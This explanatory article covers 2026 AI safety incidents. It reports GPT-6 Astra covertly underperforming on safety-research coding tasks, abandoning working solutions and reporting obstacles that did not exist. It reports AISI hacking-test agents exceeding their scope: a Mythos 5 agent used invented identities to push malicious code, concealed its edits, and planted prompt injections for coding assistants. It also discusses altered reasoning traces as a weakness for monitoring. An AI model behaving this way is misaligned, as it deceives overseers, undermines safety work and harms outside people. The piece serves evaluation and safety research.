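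In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model. To investigate, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in the names, comments and documentation in the code, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

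Open refusals explain little of this six-point gap. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed those refusals, and 4.7 points after it also removed the cases where Astra's written reasoning included a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, and telling the model to be careful widened the performance gap by half. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model is uncomfortable with work such as training other models to jailbreak. Excessive caution is less sinister than sabotage, but it is still a problem for automated red-teaming, which consists of this kind of work.

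Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success per try when it does its best and 3 per cent when it quietly underperforms, about the same proportional drop as in OpenAI's test. Over 25 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once falls from 72 to 53 per cent. The target would look safer, and the results wouldn't show why. OpenAI measured coding tasks rather than jailbreaks, so the effect on an attacker could be larger or smaller.

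Reading the attacker's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Astra altered its written reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases when OpenAI instructed it to, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all.

Testers can also check an attacker's effort by including a target with a known weakness and seeing whether the attacker finds it, or by repeating the test with an attacker from another developer. An attacker trained to succeed, such as GPT-Red, is probably less likely to hold back than a general model prompted to attack.

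### When the test does the damage

An attacker can also cause problems by trying too hard. In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across ten of those runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

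In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also mistook two real developers for targets because names and keywords happened to match, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

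Some of the actions were attacks on other AI systems. For example, an agent planted instructions where it expected automated coding assistants to read and follow them. Nobody had told it to do this, whereas people appear to have ordered most of the prompt injections found outside laboratories. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

These agents didn't have to break out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond their limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

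Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do so elsewhere. The conditions were unusual, and the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public offers of help and reusable accounts on GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

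The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data started leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. No system was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened, so harm was avoided in the meantime largely because strangers were cautious. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

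Other testers have had similar accidents, including the escapes from Irregular's test environment. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* also lists Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had hacked three companies. Together with the Hugging Face intrusion, these cases show that testing dangerous abilities requires much the same precautions as the dangers being tested.

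AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run, check that each task has a legitimate solution, and grant internet access only where someone can justify it. Testers can also use simulated tools so that the model can't reach real systems. When AISI did this, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express reports that Astra's rate fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not listed was off limits.

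The simulation harmed nobody and let AISI measure the effect of clearer instructions, but a model may recognize a simulation and behave differently in it. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent would do on the real internet has to either accept some uncertainty or test the agent there and risk causing harm.
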